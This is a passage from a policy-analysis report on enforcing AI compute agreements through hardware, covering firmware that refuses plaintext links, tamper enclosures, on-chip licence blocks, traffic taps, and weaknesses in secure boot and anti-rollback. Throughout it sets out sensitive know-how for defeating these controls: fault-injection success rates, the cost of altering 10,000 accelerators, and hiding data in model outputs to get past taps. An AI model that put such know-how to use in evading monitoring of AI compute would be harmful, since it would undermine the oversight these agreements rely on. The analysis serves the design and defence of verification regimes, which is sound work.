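Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors, as arms-control inspections do. The effort needed per device therefore matters more than whether a laboratory can open one. A method that takes a month of expert work per device would be enough to steal a secret from one accelerator but would be a poor way to remove the controls from 10,000. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state helping to design the enclosures could introduce a subtle weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular kind of laser, and exploit it later.

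Supporters of the firmware approach reply that if someone opens the casing without triggering the tamper response, only firmware that rejects unencrypted links can stop the accelerator from working.

This is a good argument for having both protections where the casing is modest, such as a seal watched by a camera, but a weaker one where the casing is strong. An attacker with the equipment to defeat a tamper-responsive enclosure may also be able to disrupt the accelerator's start-up checks. The enclosure also protects the firmware by keeping such equipment away from the chip.

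### Thousands of off-switches

Petrie's 2025 off-switch design repeats the licence check in thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, to avoid firmware's single points of failure. Each block controls an essential component, such as a piece of addition logic or a switch that routes data across the chip.

A block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls is off.
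2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. In the main design it is 128 bits long and comes from electrical noise.
3. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authorizer, such as a regulator, which signs a licence valid for that nonce alone.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
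5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts until it receives another licence.

The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to an accelerator in an unknown, shielded room with no internet connection.

Firmware still has a role, but only in carrying messages. A small processor on the chip could collect the nonces and deliver the licences, and Petrie's design treats everything outside a block as untrusted. Altered firmware could lose or delay these messages, which would leave the chip switched off, but it could not forge a licence.

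The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Petrie cites a signature-checking circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, with a little added for the remaining parts, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

Petrie aims to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The project's engineers might briefly disturb a chip's voltage to make a check fail, but such attacks are unreliable even against one circuit, and here they would have to work on thousands of circuits that run their checks at random times. The engineers might instead rewire the chip with a focused ion beam, but the most advanced chips have features too small for most of these tools to resolve, and each edit would risk damaging the essential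 logic beside it. Stealing a secret from the chip would not help, because the main design stores only public keys.

Repetition helps less against a flaw that all the blocks share. A mistake in the circuit would appear in all 10,000 blocks, and anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could license every one of them. Petrie's remedies include splitting control of the key among several parties, giving different batches of chips different keys, and mixing several kinds of block on each chip.

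One kind would use no cryptography. The manufacturer would store 10,000 secret bits in the block and give the authorizer a copy. Each nonce would select 50 of them. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the bits, so an attacker who had recorded every licence would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay per attempt, trying all the combinations would take about a year.

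Such a chip could be awkward to run. Its allowance returns to zero at power-on, so each restart would require new licences for thousands of blocks, and large clusters restart often. Petrie also warns that air-gapped data centres may object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces. The amount could be larger, since 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. Stolen data is also easy to hide in random numbers.

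The off-switch alone, like a licence check in firmware, does not solve the problem of a missing guarantee processor. The authorizer could limit the violation to one licence period by issuing licences only to owners who prove that their guarantee processors are in place. Alternatively, each guarantee processor could issue the licences itself. That would be dangerous in the main design, because a whole batch of chips has the same public key wired in and one stolen private key would unlock them all. It would be safer in another of Petrie's variants, in which the blocks hold secret keys that could differ on every chip.

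### A link controller with no plaintext mode

A more direct change to the silicon would be to build the encryption requirement into the link hardware. In the firmware approach, each link has an encryption circuit, and firmware controls when it is used. A hardwired link controller would have no path around that circuit, so no setting could turn encryption off.

This would close several gaps that the encrypted-only sequence has to guard against in firmware. The controller could not fall back to plaintext when a peer reported that it lacked encryption, and a reset could not clear the rule. Even an owner who loaded altered firmware could not restore an ordinary PCIe connection.

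However, altered firmware could agree on a key with the owner's own server and give that key to the controller. The silicon would therefore also have to check the peer, for instance by accepting a session key only after a fixed circuit had verified the peer's certificate and completed the key exchange. The signature check could be as small as the one in Petrie's blocks, but the whole exchange would need more circuitry.

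Two weaknesses would remain. Engineers have to test the links in the factory before the chip has any keys, so they would probably want a plaintext mode that a fuse later disables permanently. An attacker would try to re-enable that mode or obtain chips whose fuse was never blown. Each link would also depend on a single certificate check, without the redundancy of thousands of security blocks. A designer could combine the two approaches by making several security blocks responsible for each link.

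Advocates of firmware object that both silicon designs need new chips and could not be added to those already made. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* cites Epoch AI estimates that put the world's stock of AI accelerators in early 2026 at the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, rising to about 100 million by 2027. A mistake in silicon is also permanent, whereas the manufacturer can correct firmware with an update.

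The first point matters less as new chips replace old ones. The second is also a weakness, because an attacker can exploit the ability to change firmware after sale.

### Recording the traffic instead

Supporters of the third position want to record what goes in and out of the accelerator, rather than control what it does, so that an operator who breaks an agreement is likely to be caught. The basic tool is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it.

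A secret workload is of little use unless its operator can send instructions in and get results out. If inspectors have a complete record of the traffic across a data centre's boundary, and all of it matches work the operator has declared, the operator has no easy way to get the results of secret work out. The inspectors don't have to trust the accelerators or their firmware, and the accelerators don't need guarantee processors.

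Copying the traffic would expose the operator's trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording hashes instead. A hash is a short string computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure computer cluster, which reruns the declared computation and checks the result without showing the data to the inspectors.

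The number of checks needed does not depend on the amount of traffic. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

An operator could still hide messages in details that the hashes leave out, such as packet fields that can hold almost any number, or the timing gaps between packets. The proposed gateway device overwrites those fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. The replacement numbers must be random, and neither side should control them, so both sides commit to a number before either reveals one. The device then combines the two.

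Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, passive components that divert part of the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else is reaching the inspectors. This is a substantial advantage over flexHEG, which would require rival states to trust the same guarantee processor and the factory that made it.

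### What taps cost and what they miss

Taps can also go inside the data centre. Cankaya's research note, last updated in April 2026, estimates the cost of equipment for each location as a share of the data centre's total cost.

| Location of the taps | What they record | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Requests, results and administrative access | Under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Which models and datasets the accelerators load and save | About 0.3–0.5% |
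| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples of the numbers in a computation | About 0.2–1.5% |

The first figure, $885,000 for equipment, has a generous margin because Cankaya assumes 100 times the estimated traffic of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. xAI's Colossus 1, a facility of that size, cost about $9.3 billion. But the estimates leave out the physical security needed to stop the operator from running another cable, and that security could cost more than the taps.

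Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trading, but the complete gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to be tested empirically. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

The largest gaps are inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, while taps further out provide less information. Optical splitters do not work on the copper cables inside racks such as the NVL72. Cankaya expects that one of NVIDIA's planned 576-accelerator racks could pretrain a model that counts as frontier today. Google's TPU pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training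 run could finish without sending traffic through a tap between pods. In such cases, inspectors would depend on the taps at the storage links and the boundary.

Those boundary taps can also miss hidden data. Small numerical differences between runs mean that inspectors cannot always reproduce an AI model's output exactly, and an operator can hide data in the variation they tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word) this way. For 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

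Cankaya is more hopeful and suggests in a research note that strict rules on outgoing data could reduce hidden traffic to around 100 bits a second, but calls this rough estimate the most important unknown in deciding whether boundary taps are enough. In the note's test case, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs produces 100 million tokens a second, and smuggling out 0.1% of this output would require 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second. If each token could carry 0.1 hidden bits, the cluster could hide 10 megabits a second, so boundary taps would fail this test unless inspectors could reproduce outputs more exactly. That may be achievable, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a large model's computations repeatable.

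Encryption also makes it harder to combine taps with an encrypted-only rule, because a tap on an encrypted link records only ciphertext. If the operator holds the keys, it can give them to inspectors later. But if the keys exist only inside the chips and disappear after use, Cankaya notes, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them. An encrypted-only rule would create keys of this kind between accelerators and guarantee processors. Either the guarantee processors would have to save the keys for inspectors, or the taps would have to be placed where the traffic is already decrypted.

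Cankaya expects a worldwide system to start with taps at the boundary, add storage taps over some months or a year, and reach the links between accelerators over several years. One bottleneck is the optical switch that selects which link to sample. Covering the equivalent of 100 million H100s, at one switch per 256, would take about 390,000 switches. The industry made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast for 2029 is just over 50,000.

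### Is detection enough?

Supporters of firmware object that a tap cannot stop anything. Inspectors may find a false record only after the forbidden model exists, and an operator who no longer cares about the agreement can disconnect the tap. Traffic that takes another route goes unrecorded. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else guards the building against hidden connections, and they exclude undeclared data centres from their scope. No tap would monitor a smuggled accelerator in a secret facility, but a firmware rule would still apply there if the manufacturer had installed it before shipping the chip.

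Detecting violations may be enough to sustain an agreement between states. Petrie and colleagues report a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement is stable if violations are detected quickly enough to keep the violator's chance of winning an AI race at or below 75%. The participants must also believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and must value victory less than 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. The model is less reassuring about terrorist groups, which may be indifferent to punishment, and states powerful enough to resist it, and Petrie and colleagues cite both as reasons for wanting automatic enforcement.

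The table compares the positions, with the two silicon designs in separate rows. The times assume that manufacturers cooperate where a design needs them.

| Position | What it must trust | What a single failure exposes | When it could be deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware that refuses plaintext links | The manufacturer's signing key, the start-up checks and the firmware itself | Possibly every accelerator of the same model, if a signed file without the rule gets out | Months for a basic licence check; 2–4 years or more with guarantee processors |
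| Secure enclosure | The casing, its sensors, the interlock and the supply chain | The accelerators in one enclosure, or more if the method is cheap to repeat | 1–3 years for tamper-evident casings; no firm date for casings that resist states |
| Embedded off-switches | The chip's design and manufacture, and the authorizer's key | Very little if one block fails; every chip in a batch if its key is stolen | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development |
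| Link controller with no plaintext mode | The chip's design and manufacture, and whoever certifies approved peers | One link if its check fails; every chip that accepts a stolen certification key | Probably similar to embedded off-switches |
| Outside measurement | Physical monitoring of the site, and each side's own equipment | All traffic on an unrecorded cable | Months for a demonstration; boundary taps first, and several years for links between accelerators |

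## Whether secure boot keeps altered firmware out

A firmware rule against plaintext links restrains owners only if they cannot replace the firmware. Secure boot is meant to stop them from replacing it. Each stage of start-up code runs the next stage only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer. This stops an owner who only edits the firmware file, but researchers with physical access have defeated secure boot on several chips.

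### How a chip checks its firmware

Before releasing firmware, the manufacturer hashes it and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A typical chip then goes through these steps each time it starts:

1. It runs its boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer built into the silicon and that nobody can change afterwards.
2. The boot ROM loads the next stage of firmware, with its signature and the public key, usually from a memory chip on the board.
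3. It hashes the public key and compares the result with a value fixed in the silicon, so that the owner cannot substitute another key.
4. It hashes the firmware and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. If everything matches, it hands control to the new stage, which checks the following stage in the same way. Otherwise the chip stops.

The whole chain depends on step 3. Owners who get the chip to accept their own public key can sign any firmware, and every later check will pass. AMD's processors have failed at this step in two ways.

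Secure boot can leave firmware vulnerable even when every step works. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, point out that a valid signature does not show that firmware is free of flaws or that the manufacturer has not withdrawn it. Secure boot also checks firmware only when the chip loads it, so it cannot stop an owner from using a bug to take control of approved firmware while it is running.

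### Measured boot and attestation

Measured boot records the firmware that runs but does not block unapproved firmware. Each boot stage hashes the next one, stores the hash in registers that later code can add to but not erase, and then runs that stage. During attestation, the chip signs the hashes and sends them to a verifier, who compares them with the expected values.

On NVIDIA's H100, the signed report has 64 records, each with the hash of a firmware component or a setting. The verifier confirms that the GPU's certificate traces back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values. If anything does not match, users can decline to send their data to the GPU.

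A guarantee processor could require an attestation report on an accelerator's firmware before agreeing on session keys, and reject the accelerator if the firmware has been altered. This would keep altered accelerators out of an approved cluster. But an owner could still remove the guarantee processor and run the accelerator on firmware that accepts plaintext, which requires neither the report nor the keys.

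### The boot chain of an NVIDIA accelerator

NVIDIA has published little about how its data-centre GPUs start. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together an account from patents, talks and the behaviour of NVIDIA's partly open-source driver. They extended it in 2026 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues). On the H100, the chain has up to four processors:

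- An external root of trust, a separate security chip on some boards, starts before the GPU and authenticates the first firmware the GPU will run.
- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the GPU's own root of trust. Its boot ROM authenticates the same firmware again.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. The FSP checks and starts a small loader, which then checks and starts the GSP's main firmware.
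- SEC2, a security processor, decrypts and verifies data for confidential computing. The GSP apparently starts it, but the details are hidden inside the chip.

The account of the double check comes from an NVIDIA engineer's answer to a question on the company's developer forum about how the GPU's root of trust relates to SEC2. The engineer considers the external chip the more fundamental of the two because it starts first and controls updates to the board's firmware memory. For an encrypted-only rule, the FSP's own check is probably more useful, since an owner can rework a circuit board more easily than the inside of a GPU.

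The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so the owner's computer supplies the file. This is safe as long as the GPU copies the file into its own protected memory before checking it, because otherwise the owner could swap the file after the check but before the GPU uses it. Gu and colleagues describe the GPU copying the file first and then checking it.

The chain is also simpler than on the previous generation, Ampere. There, the driver had to coordinate several pieces of code on two processors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, also in the kernel documentation, describes one of these pieces, which came from the board's memory and verified the firmware for other processors on the GPU. From the H100 onwards, the driver sends the FSP a single message with the loader's location, hash, signature and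 public key.

The driver supplies the public key along with the signature. The FSP presumably checks that key against something fixed in the hardware, because otherwise anyone could sign firmware with their own key. The kernel documentation does not explain how this check works.

Published accounts also differ on which processor does what. The FSP handles the attestation report according to an NVIDIA talk, SEC2 handles it according to NVIDIA's patents, and part of the GSP's firmware signs it according to the forum answer. Gu and colleagues consider the difference between the FSP and SEC2 harmless because both are inside the trusted part of the GPU. The difference would matter more for an encrypted-only rule, because an auditor would have to know which firmware image contains the rule.

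### Settings, management controllers and link encryption

Two other processors, both outside the GPU, can deliver firmware updates to it. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC) lets an administrator control the machine remotely, even when its operating system is not running. NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards also have an HGX management controller (HMC), which manages the GPUs on the board. Neither controller can sign updates, so a GPU with working secure boot should reject any altered firmware they deliver.

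Settings do not have the same protection. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can freely change a GPU's confidential-computing settings from the host or through the BMC. The kernel documentation describes an interface in the FSP for changing the GPU's configuration without new firmware. It covers settings including confidential-computing mode and NVLink configuration, and each setting has a stored value that takes effect the next time the GPU starts.

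On today's H100, an owner who wants plaintext links does not need to attack secure boot, because encryption is optional. Secure boot would help enforce encrypted links only if NVIDIA made encryption mandatory.

When the option is on, several components share control of the encryption. The GSP and the driver agree on a master secret and derive 44 session keys from it. Copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory, use 32 of these keys. The GSP and SEC2 use six each, though SEC2 can only decrypt. The GSP therefore comes closest to controlling link encryption, but either the FSP or SEC2 determines whether the option is on. Public descriptions don't specify which processor would manage the keys for NVLink, or for encryption built into the PCIe connection itself.

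### An owner with the chip in hand

NVIDIA designed these protections for someone who rents a GPU and does not trust the company operating it. The operator may control the host, tap the PCIe connection, install other firmware or unplug the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the design does not try to stop the operator from shutting the machine down, or an attacker from opening the chip's package to probe the inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

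Under an encrypted-only rule, the adversary is the owner, who may be both the operator and the user. In confidential computing, the user's side holds one end of the encrypted connection and is trusted with the keys. In the start-up procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the user's side verifies the GPU, but the GPU does not verify the user's side. Checking for an approved peer would therefore require new firmware rather than a stricter setting of an existing check.

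The risk of destroying chips is also less of a deterrent. An owner of 10,000 accelerators can destroy a hundred while learning how to alter the rest, with no customer to notice and no time limit. The owner also has good reason not to install the manufacturer's patches.

In an essay, Chris Rohlf (2024) compares hardware controls for AI chips to the digital locks that protect films and games from their buyers. He notes that Apple's security processor in the iPhone has largely resisted attack, but expects a state trying to escape export controls to invest far more than people who unlock phones. He also argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A programming error shared by every chip would be cheap to exploit, but having to extract a unique key from each chip could make the attack expensive.

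### Flaws in firmware with a valid signature

Gu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the H100. They modified the driver to record its exchanges with the GPU and found that the driver encrypts the contents of commands to the GSP but not their headers. Someone who controls the host could change these headers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They also tried to read every location in the GPU's 16-megabyte control area from the host. In confidential-computing mode, 1,042 locations still returned data, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do.

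None of these findings, which the researchers reported to NVIDIA, let them run altered firmware, but they were looking for leaks of users' data, not ways past secure boot. The earlier attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that they list do not include one on the H100's boot chain either. This is mildly reassuring, but few outsiders have had a reason to attack the boot chain, because owners can already run an H100 as they like.

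Management controllers have a worse record. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-0114* describes a flaw on eight-GPU Hopper boards that let someone with administrator access to the BMC gain administrator access to the HMC, and possibly run code there. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025), the cause was a debugging feature left too accessible. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed a flaw with the same effect on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems in September 2025.

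An outside hacker would have to break into the BMC before using such a flaw, but an owner already has administrator access. The attack costs almost nothing and works on every board that lacks the fix. It does not give the attacker NVIDIA's signing key, so the GPU should still reject altered firmware. But it would defeat a scheme that relied on the HMC to lock settings or report firmware versions accurately.

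Some GPUs load firmware without verifying a signature. *FAARM* (2025) describes how this made an attack called MOLE possible on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are found mainly in phones and load their firmware from the host. It proposes that the most privileged code on the main processor check the firmware before it loads. That check would not work for a plug-in accelerator under an encrypted-only rule, because the owner supplies the main processor.

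### A faulty signature check

Secure boot can also fail because the check itself is flawed. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD about a flaw, which they called EntrySign, in how its processors verify microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Solar Designer (2025) quotes their explanation in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

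AMD used a function called AES-CMAC where it needed a secure hash. With a secure hash, nobody can find different data that gives the same result. With AES-CMAC, anyone who has the key can, and every AMD chip had to contain the key to perform the check. Extracting it from one chip would therefore have exposed every other chip that used the same key.

The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example printed in a US government standard. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. They used the key to create public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's, and microcode that passed the signature check.

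TechSpot reported that an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine but no physical access or special equipment. The forgery does not depend on luck, and the same file works on any vulnerable processor of the right type. An equivalent mistake in an accelerator would be the worst case for an encrypted-only rule, because one person could remove the rule from a whole product line.

AMD fixed the check by switching to a secure hash. It sent the fix to its customers 83 days after Google's report, and computer makers then had to pass it on. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* notice (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and states that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's maker. Without that firmware, a machine can keep running the last microcode version compatible with the old check.

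Letting machines keep working without the fix is a sensible compromise for owners who want to be secure but have not updated yet. It also allows owners who want to keep the flaw to decline the fix.

### Faults during the check

A correct check can still give the wrong answer if the chip malfunctions while performing it. In fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage drop, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, hoping it will skip an instruction or make an error at the right moment.

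*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reports such an attack on the secure processor inside AMD's Epyc server processors. The researchers replaced AMD's public key with their own and used brief voltage drops to disrupt the boot ROM as it compared the key's hash. The attacker needs access to the inside of the server and a cheap microcontroller, which is small enough to leave there. The attack worked on all three generations tested, Zen 1 to Zen 3.

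Only about 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded, but each took about three seconds and the equipment repeated them automatically. The average wait for a success was between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes. The researchers prepared one of the processors for the attack in under four hours. They concluded that AMD could not easily fix the affected processors and proposed protections for future ones.

The Xbox One is a closer match to the threat model, because Microsoft designed the games console to resist tampering by its owners. Its boot ROM required two kinds of signature. It also isolated parts of its memory, disabled debugging connections and added random delays to make attacks harder to time precisely. The boot ROM went unbroken for about 12 years, until Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack in 2026.

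Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* explains that the attack on the console needs two voltage glitches in the same start-up. One prevents the chip from isolating its memory, and the other diverts it into running the attacker's data. Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one attempt in 10,000, and finding the right timing took millions of attempts. In *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, Schneier (2026) relays a report that the attacker can then run unsigned code at every level of the system, and that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because the boot ROM is part of the silicon.

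Twelve years is much longer than the 2.7 to 3.9 years for which an accelerator stays useful for frontier work, so a boot ROM as strong as the Xbox's might last long enough. But Rohlf's point about motivation applies here too, since hobbyists and independent researchers attack consoles, while a state with well-equipped laboratories could attack a control on frontier AI. The researchers published their attack on AMD's Zen 3 Epyc server processors in August 2021, five months after the processors launched.

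### Stolen attestation keys

An owner can leave the accelerator's firmware unaltered and give it false information about what is on the other end of the link. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of Intel and AMD servers. These servers encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By recording the memory traffic while an Intel server signed a single attestation report, the researchers could recognize repeated values and work out the secret key.

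Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attack equipment cost under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The attacker needs physical access to one server and control of its operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the attack time as about 15 minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen keys came from fully updated machines. One stolen key is enough to sign false reports for any number of other computers.

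The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on an unprotected GPU. They presented a report from a GPU in a different computer, and do not claim to have extracted a key from the GPU itself. An H100's memory is inside the chip's package, which makes it much harder to tap than a server's memory modules. NVIDIA relies on this and does not encrypt the memory, so an attacker who managed to tap it could read the data directly.

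Under an encrypted-only rule, a stolen key could make an ordinary server look like an approved guarantee processor, and the accelerator's firmware, working as designed, would accept the server's commands. Keeping the guarantee processor's secrets out of external memory would help prevent such theft. The accelerator should also accept a report only if it is tied to the session key the two devices are agreeing on, so that an owner could not use a report from another machine.

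Intel has said that it cannot fix the memory encryption with an update. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will stop physical attacks of this kind. Some services that rely on these processors now check that the hardware is in a known, secure data centre, which implies that the chip alone cannot withstand attacks by someone who has physical possession of it.

### What it would take to alter 10,000 accelerators

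The attacks differ greatly in how much work remains after the first success.

| Attack | Work on each further device | What the first success provides |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault on AMD's secure processor | Fit and tune the equipment, then repeat the fault at every reset | Signing keys for false reports, and decrypted firmware to study |
| Voltage faults on the Xbox One | The same, with two faults in one start-up | Decrypted firmware to study |
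| EntrySign | Load a file | Forged microcode for every vulnerable processor of the same type |
| Management-controller flaws | Run the same commands on each board | A repeatable method, but no way to sign GPU firmware |
| TEE.fail | None | False reports from any number of computers |

Attacks that spread as a file or a key are the most serious, because using them on each additional accelerator costs almost nothing. But attacking each chip separately may also be affordable. The researchers who attacked AMD's processors spent about half an hour on hands-on tuning for each one. Nobody has shown that accelerators are equally vulnerable, but if they were, tuning the attack for 10,000 chips would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work, plus the time to install the equipment. An owner who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on accelerators could easily pay for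 this.

Restarting would be the greater nuisance, because the boot ROM repeats its check at every reset and the owner would have to induce the fault again. If the wait for a successful fault were random, with an average of 46.5 minutes per chip, the slowest of 10,000 chips would take about seven and a half hours. The owner could tolerate that delay if full resets were rare. Where inspections take place, the extra equipment in thousands of servers would also be hard to hide.

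A cluster limit takes even less work to defeat, because a few altered accelerators can pass data between clusters that are otherwise intact. An owner might need to alter only one accelerator per cluster to join 16 clusters of 256, which would take 64 hours at four hours of preparation per chip. To enforce a cluster limit, secure boot has to withstand attacks on individual chips as well as attacks that spread.

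A fault attack on one chip can also help an owner attack others without opening them. AMD encrypts some of its Zen 3 firmware, and the researchers decrypted it using the access they gained from their fault attack. An owner could do the same to one accelerator in a laboratory, search the decrypted firmware for a programming error, and exploit that error on all their other accelerators.

### Making secure boot harder to defeat

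Repeating the check is a simple defence against faults. If one fault works in 0.2% of attempts, two independent faults in the same start-up would both work about once in 250,000 attempts. At three seconds an attempt, the average wait would rise from under half an hour to about nine days, and the slowest of 10,000 chips would take around three months. This would make large clusters impractical even for a patient owner. The estimate assumes that one disturbance cannot defeat both checks, and designers would have to test that on real chips. Repeating the check would also do little to protect a cluster limit, since altering 16 chips would still be feasible.

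*One Glitch to Rule Them All* lists related measures in software. Code can represent "valid" and "invalid" by values that differ in many bits, so that a single error does not turn one into the other. It can also count its steps to detect any that the chip skipped. These measures slow start-up slightly, which hardly matters on an accelerator that runs for weeks.

Hardware can also detect voltage tampering. An NVIDIA patent describes circuits in separately powered parts of a chip that monitor one another's voltage and raise an alarm if it drops suddenly. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* calls this promising but warns that some voltage patterns might cause an error without triggering the alarm. Moving the voltage regulator inside the chip would not be enough either, because an attacker could use electromagnetic pulses instead.

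Another measure limits the damage after a successful fault. AMD derived its chips' attestation keys from the firmware's version number, so the researchers gave their own firmware the highest possible number and obtained keys for every version. They recommend deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead, so that altered firmware gets a key that no verifier will accept. The H100 already mixes firmware measurements into its attestation key. Hash-derived keys would not have helped on the Xbox One, where the attacker gained control inside the boot ROM before it derived any keys. They also would not stop altered firmware from accepting plaintext.

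NVIDIA appears to use formal verification for some of its security code. This can rule out whole classes of programming error, including the memory errors that Rohlf expects in code of this kind. But a proof normally assumes that the processor executes each instruction correctly, and a fault attack breaks that assumption. Verification would also have missed EntrySign if AMD's specification had called for AES-CMAC, because the code would have matched the specification.

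Outside reviewers might have caught it, since the key was in a public document. Two open-source projects make such review possible. Caliptra, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others, is a root of trust that chip designers can build into larger chips. OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip. Rival governments could examine an encrypted-only rule built on such a design more easily than NVIDIA's closed firmware, although they would still need evidence that the factory had built the chip as published.

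Publishing the design would also remove only limited protection. Rohlf expects a state to be able to extract firmware and search it for flaws, and argues that disguising the code cannot guarantee protection. AI models that can analyse machine code reduce the expert labour this takes, so secrecy probably delays attackers less now than when he wrote in 2024.

Manufacturers can use the same models to find flaws before the owner does, with the advantage of having the original source code. But a patch works only if it reaches the accelerator before the owner exploits the flaw, and the owner has to allow the update. A guarantee processor could enforce updates by withholding session keys from any accelerator that does not attest to current firmware. The chip would also have to reject the older version, which still has a valid signature. No patch can change the boot ROM, so the manufacturer has to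 find any flaws in it before the chip goes into production. The owner can keep looking for them as long as the accelerator is worth using.

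## Whether anti-rollback fuses stop a return to older firmware

A valid signature shows that the manufacturer once approved a firmware release, but not that it still approves it. If NVIDIA added an encrypted-only rule to the H100's firmware, every earlier release would still have a valid NVIDIA signature, and an owner who had kept a copy could load it to restore plaintext links. An owner could also reload a release that contains the rule but has a flaw that lets them evade it, because fixing the flaw in the next release does not invalidate the old release's signature.

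Anti-rollback makes the chip refuse firmware older than a stored minimum version. It does not help if a new release drops a restriction by mistake. In 2021 NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes this restriction as probably more complicated than a licence check, because it had to distinguish mining from other work. Soon afterwards, NVIDIA itself reportedly released a driver that lifted the restriction. A driver is ordinary software, but firmware with the same mistake would pass both the signature check and the version check. Withdrawing the file would not remove the copies that owners had already downloaded.

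### How the check works

Every firmware image contains a security version number, *v*, which the signature protects from editing. The chip stores a minimum, *m*. At start-up, it runs the image only if the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *m*. The chip can raise *m* but never lower it. If *m* is 8, the chip runs versions 8 and 9 but refuses version 7.

Petrie and Aarne's source for anti-rollback fuses is a secure-boot paper from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. They also want the fuses on the guarantee processor.

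The security version number is separate from the ordinary release number. A manufacturer can leave it unchanged across several releases and raise it only after fixing a security flaw. Operators can then move freely between releases that share a security version number.

The chip needs to keep *m* somewhere the owner cannot rewrite. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues common security weaknesses, warns that someone who can change the stored number could lower it to allow old firmware or raise it to block future updates. It recommends storing the number in fuses and tightly controlling who can write to them.

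A fuse starts as a 0, and the chip can permanently change it to a 1, which engineers call burning the fuse. Chips store *m* as the number of burned fuses, so burning one more raises *m* from 7 to 8. Ordinary binary numbers wouldn't work, because going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) would mean turning three 1s back into 0s.

Each increase therefore uses up at least one fuse. Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a chip that needs 255 fuses to store a number that would fit in eight rewritable bits. The open-source root of trust Caliptra has 128 fuse bits for its own firmware version.

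CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, which covers chips built around Caliptra, allots only 32 bits each to some other components. It recommends keeping three copies of each bit and treating the bit as burned if any copy is, because a fuse is far more likely to get stuck at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. With three copies, 32 bits allow only ten version increases, or one every four to five months over the 3.9 years that an accelerator might stay useful for frontier work.

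When the fuses run out, the chip still rejects firmware below the highest minimum version, but it cannot block any flawed release that comes later. CHIPS Alliance expects chips to run out rarely because a manufacturer can release new versions without raising the minimum. An encrypted-only rule could make this more common by giving owners a reason to keep looking for flaws, so a designer should probably provide more fuses.

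### When the minimum rises

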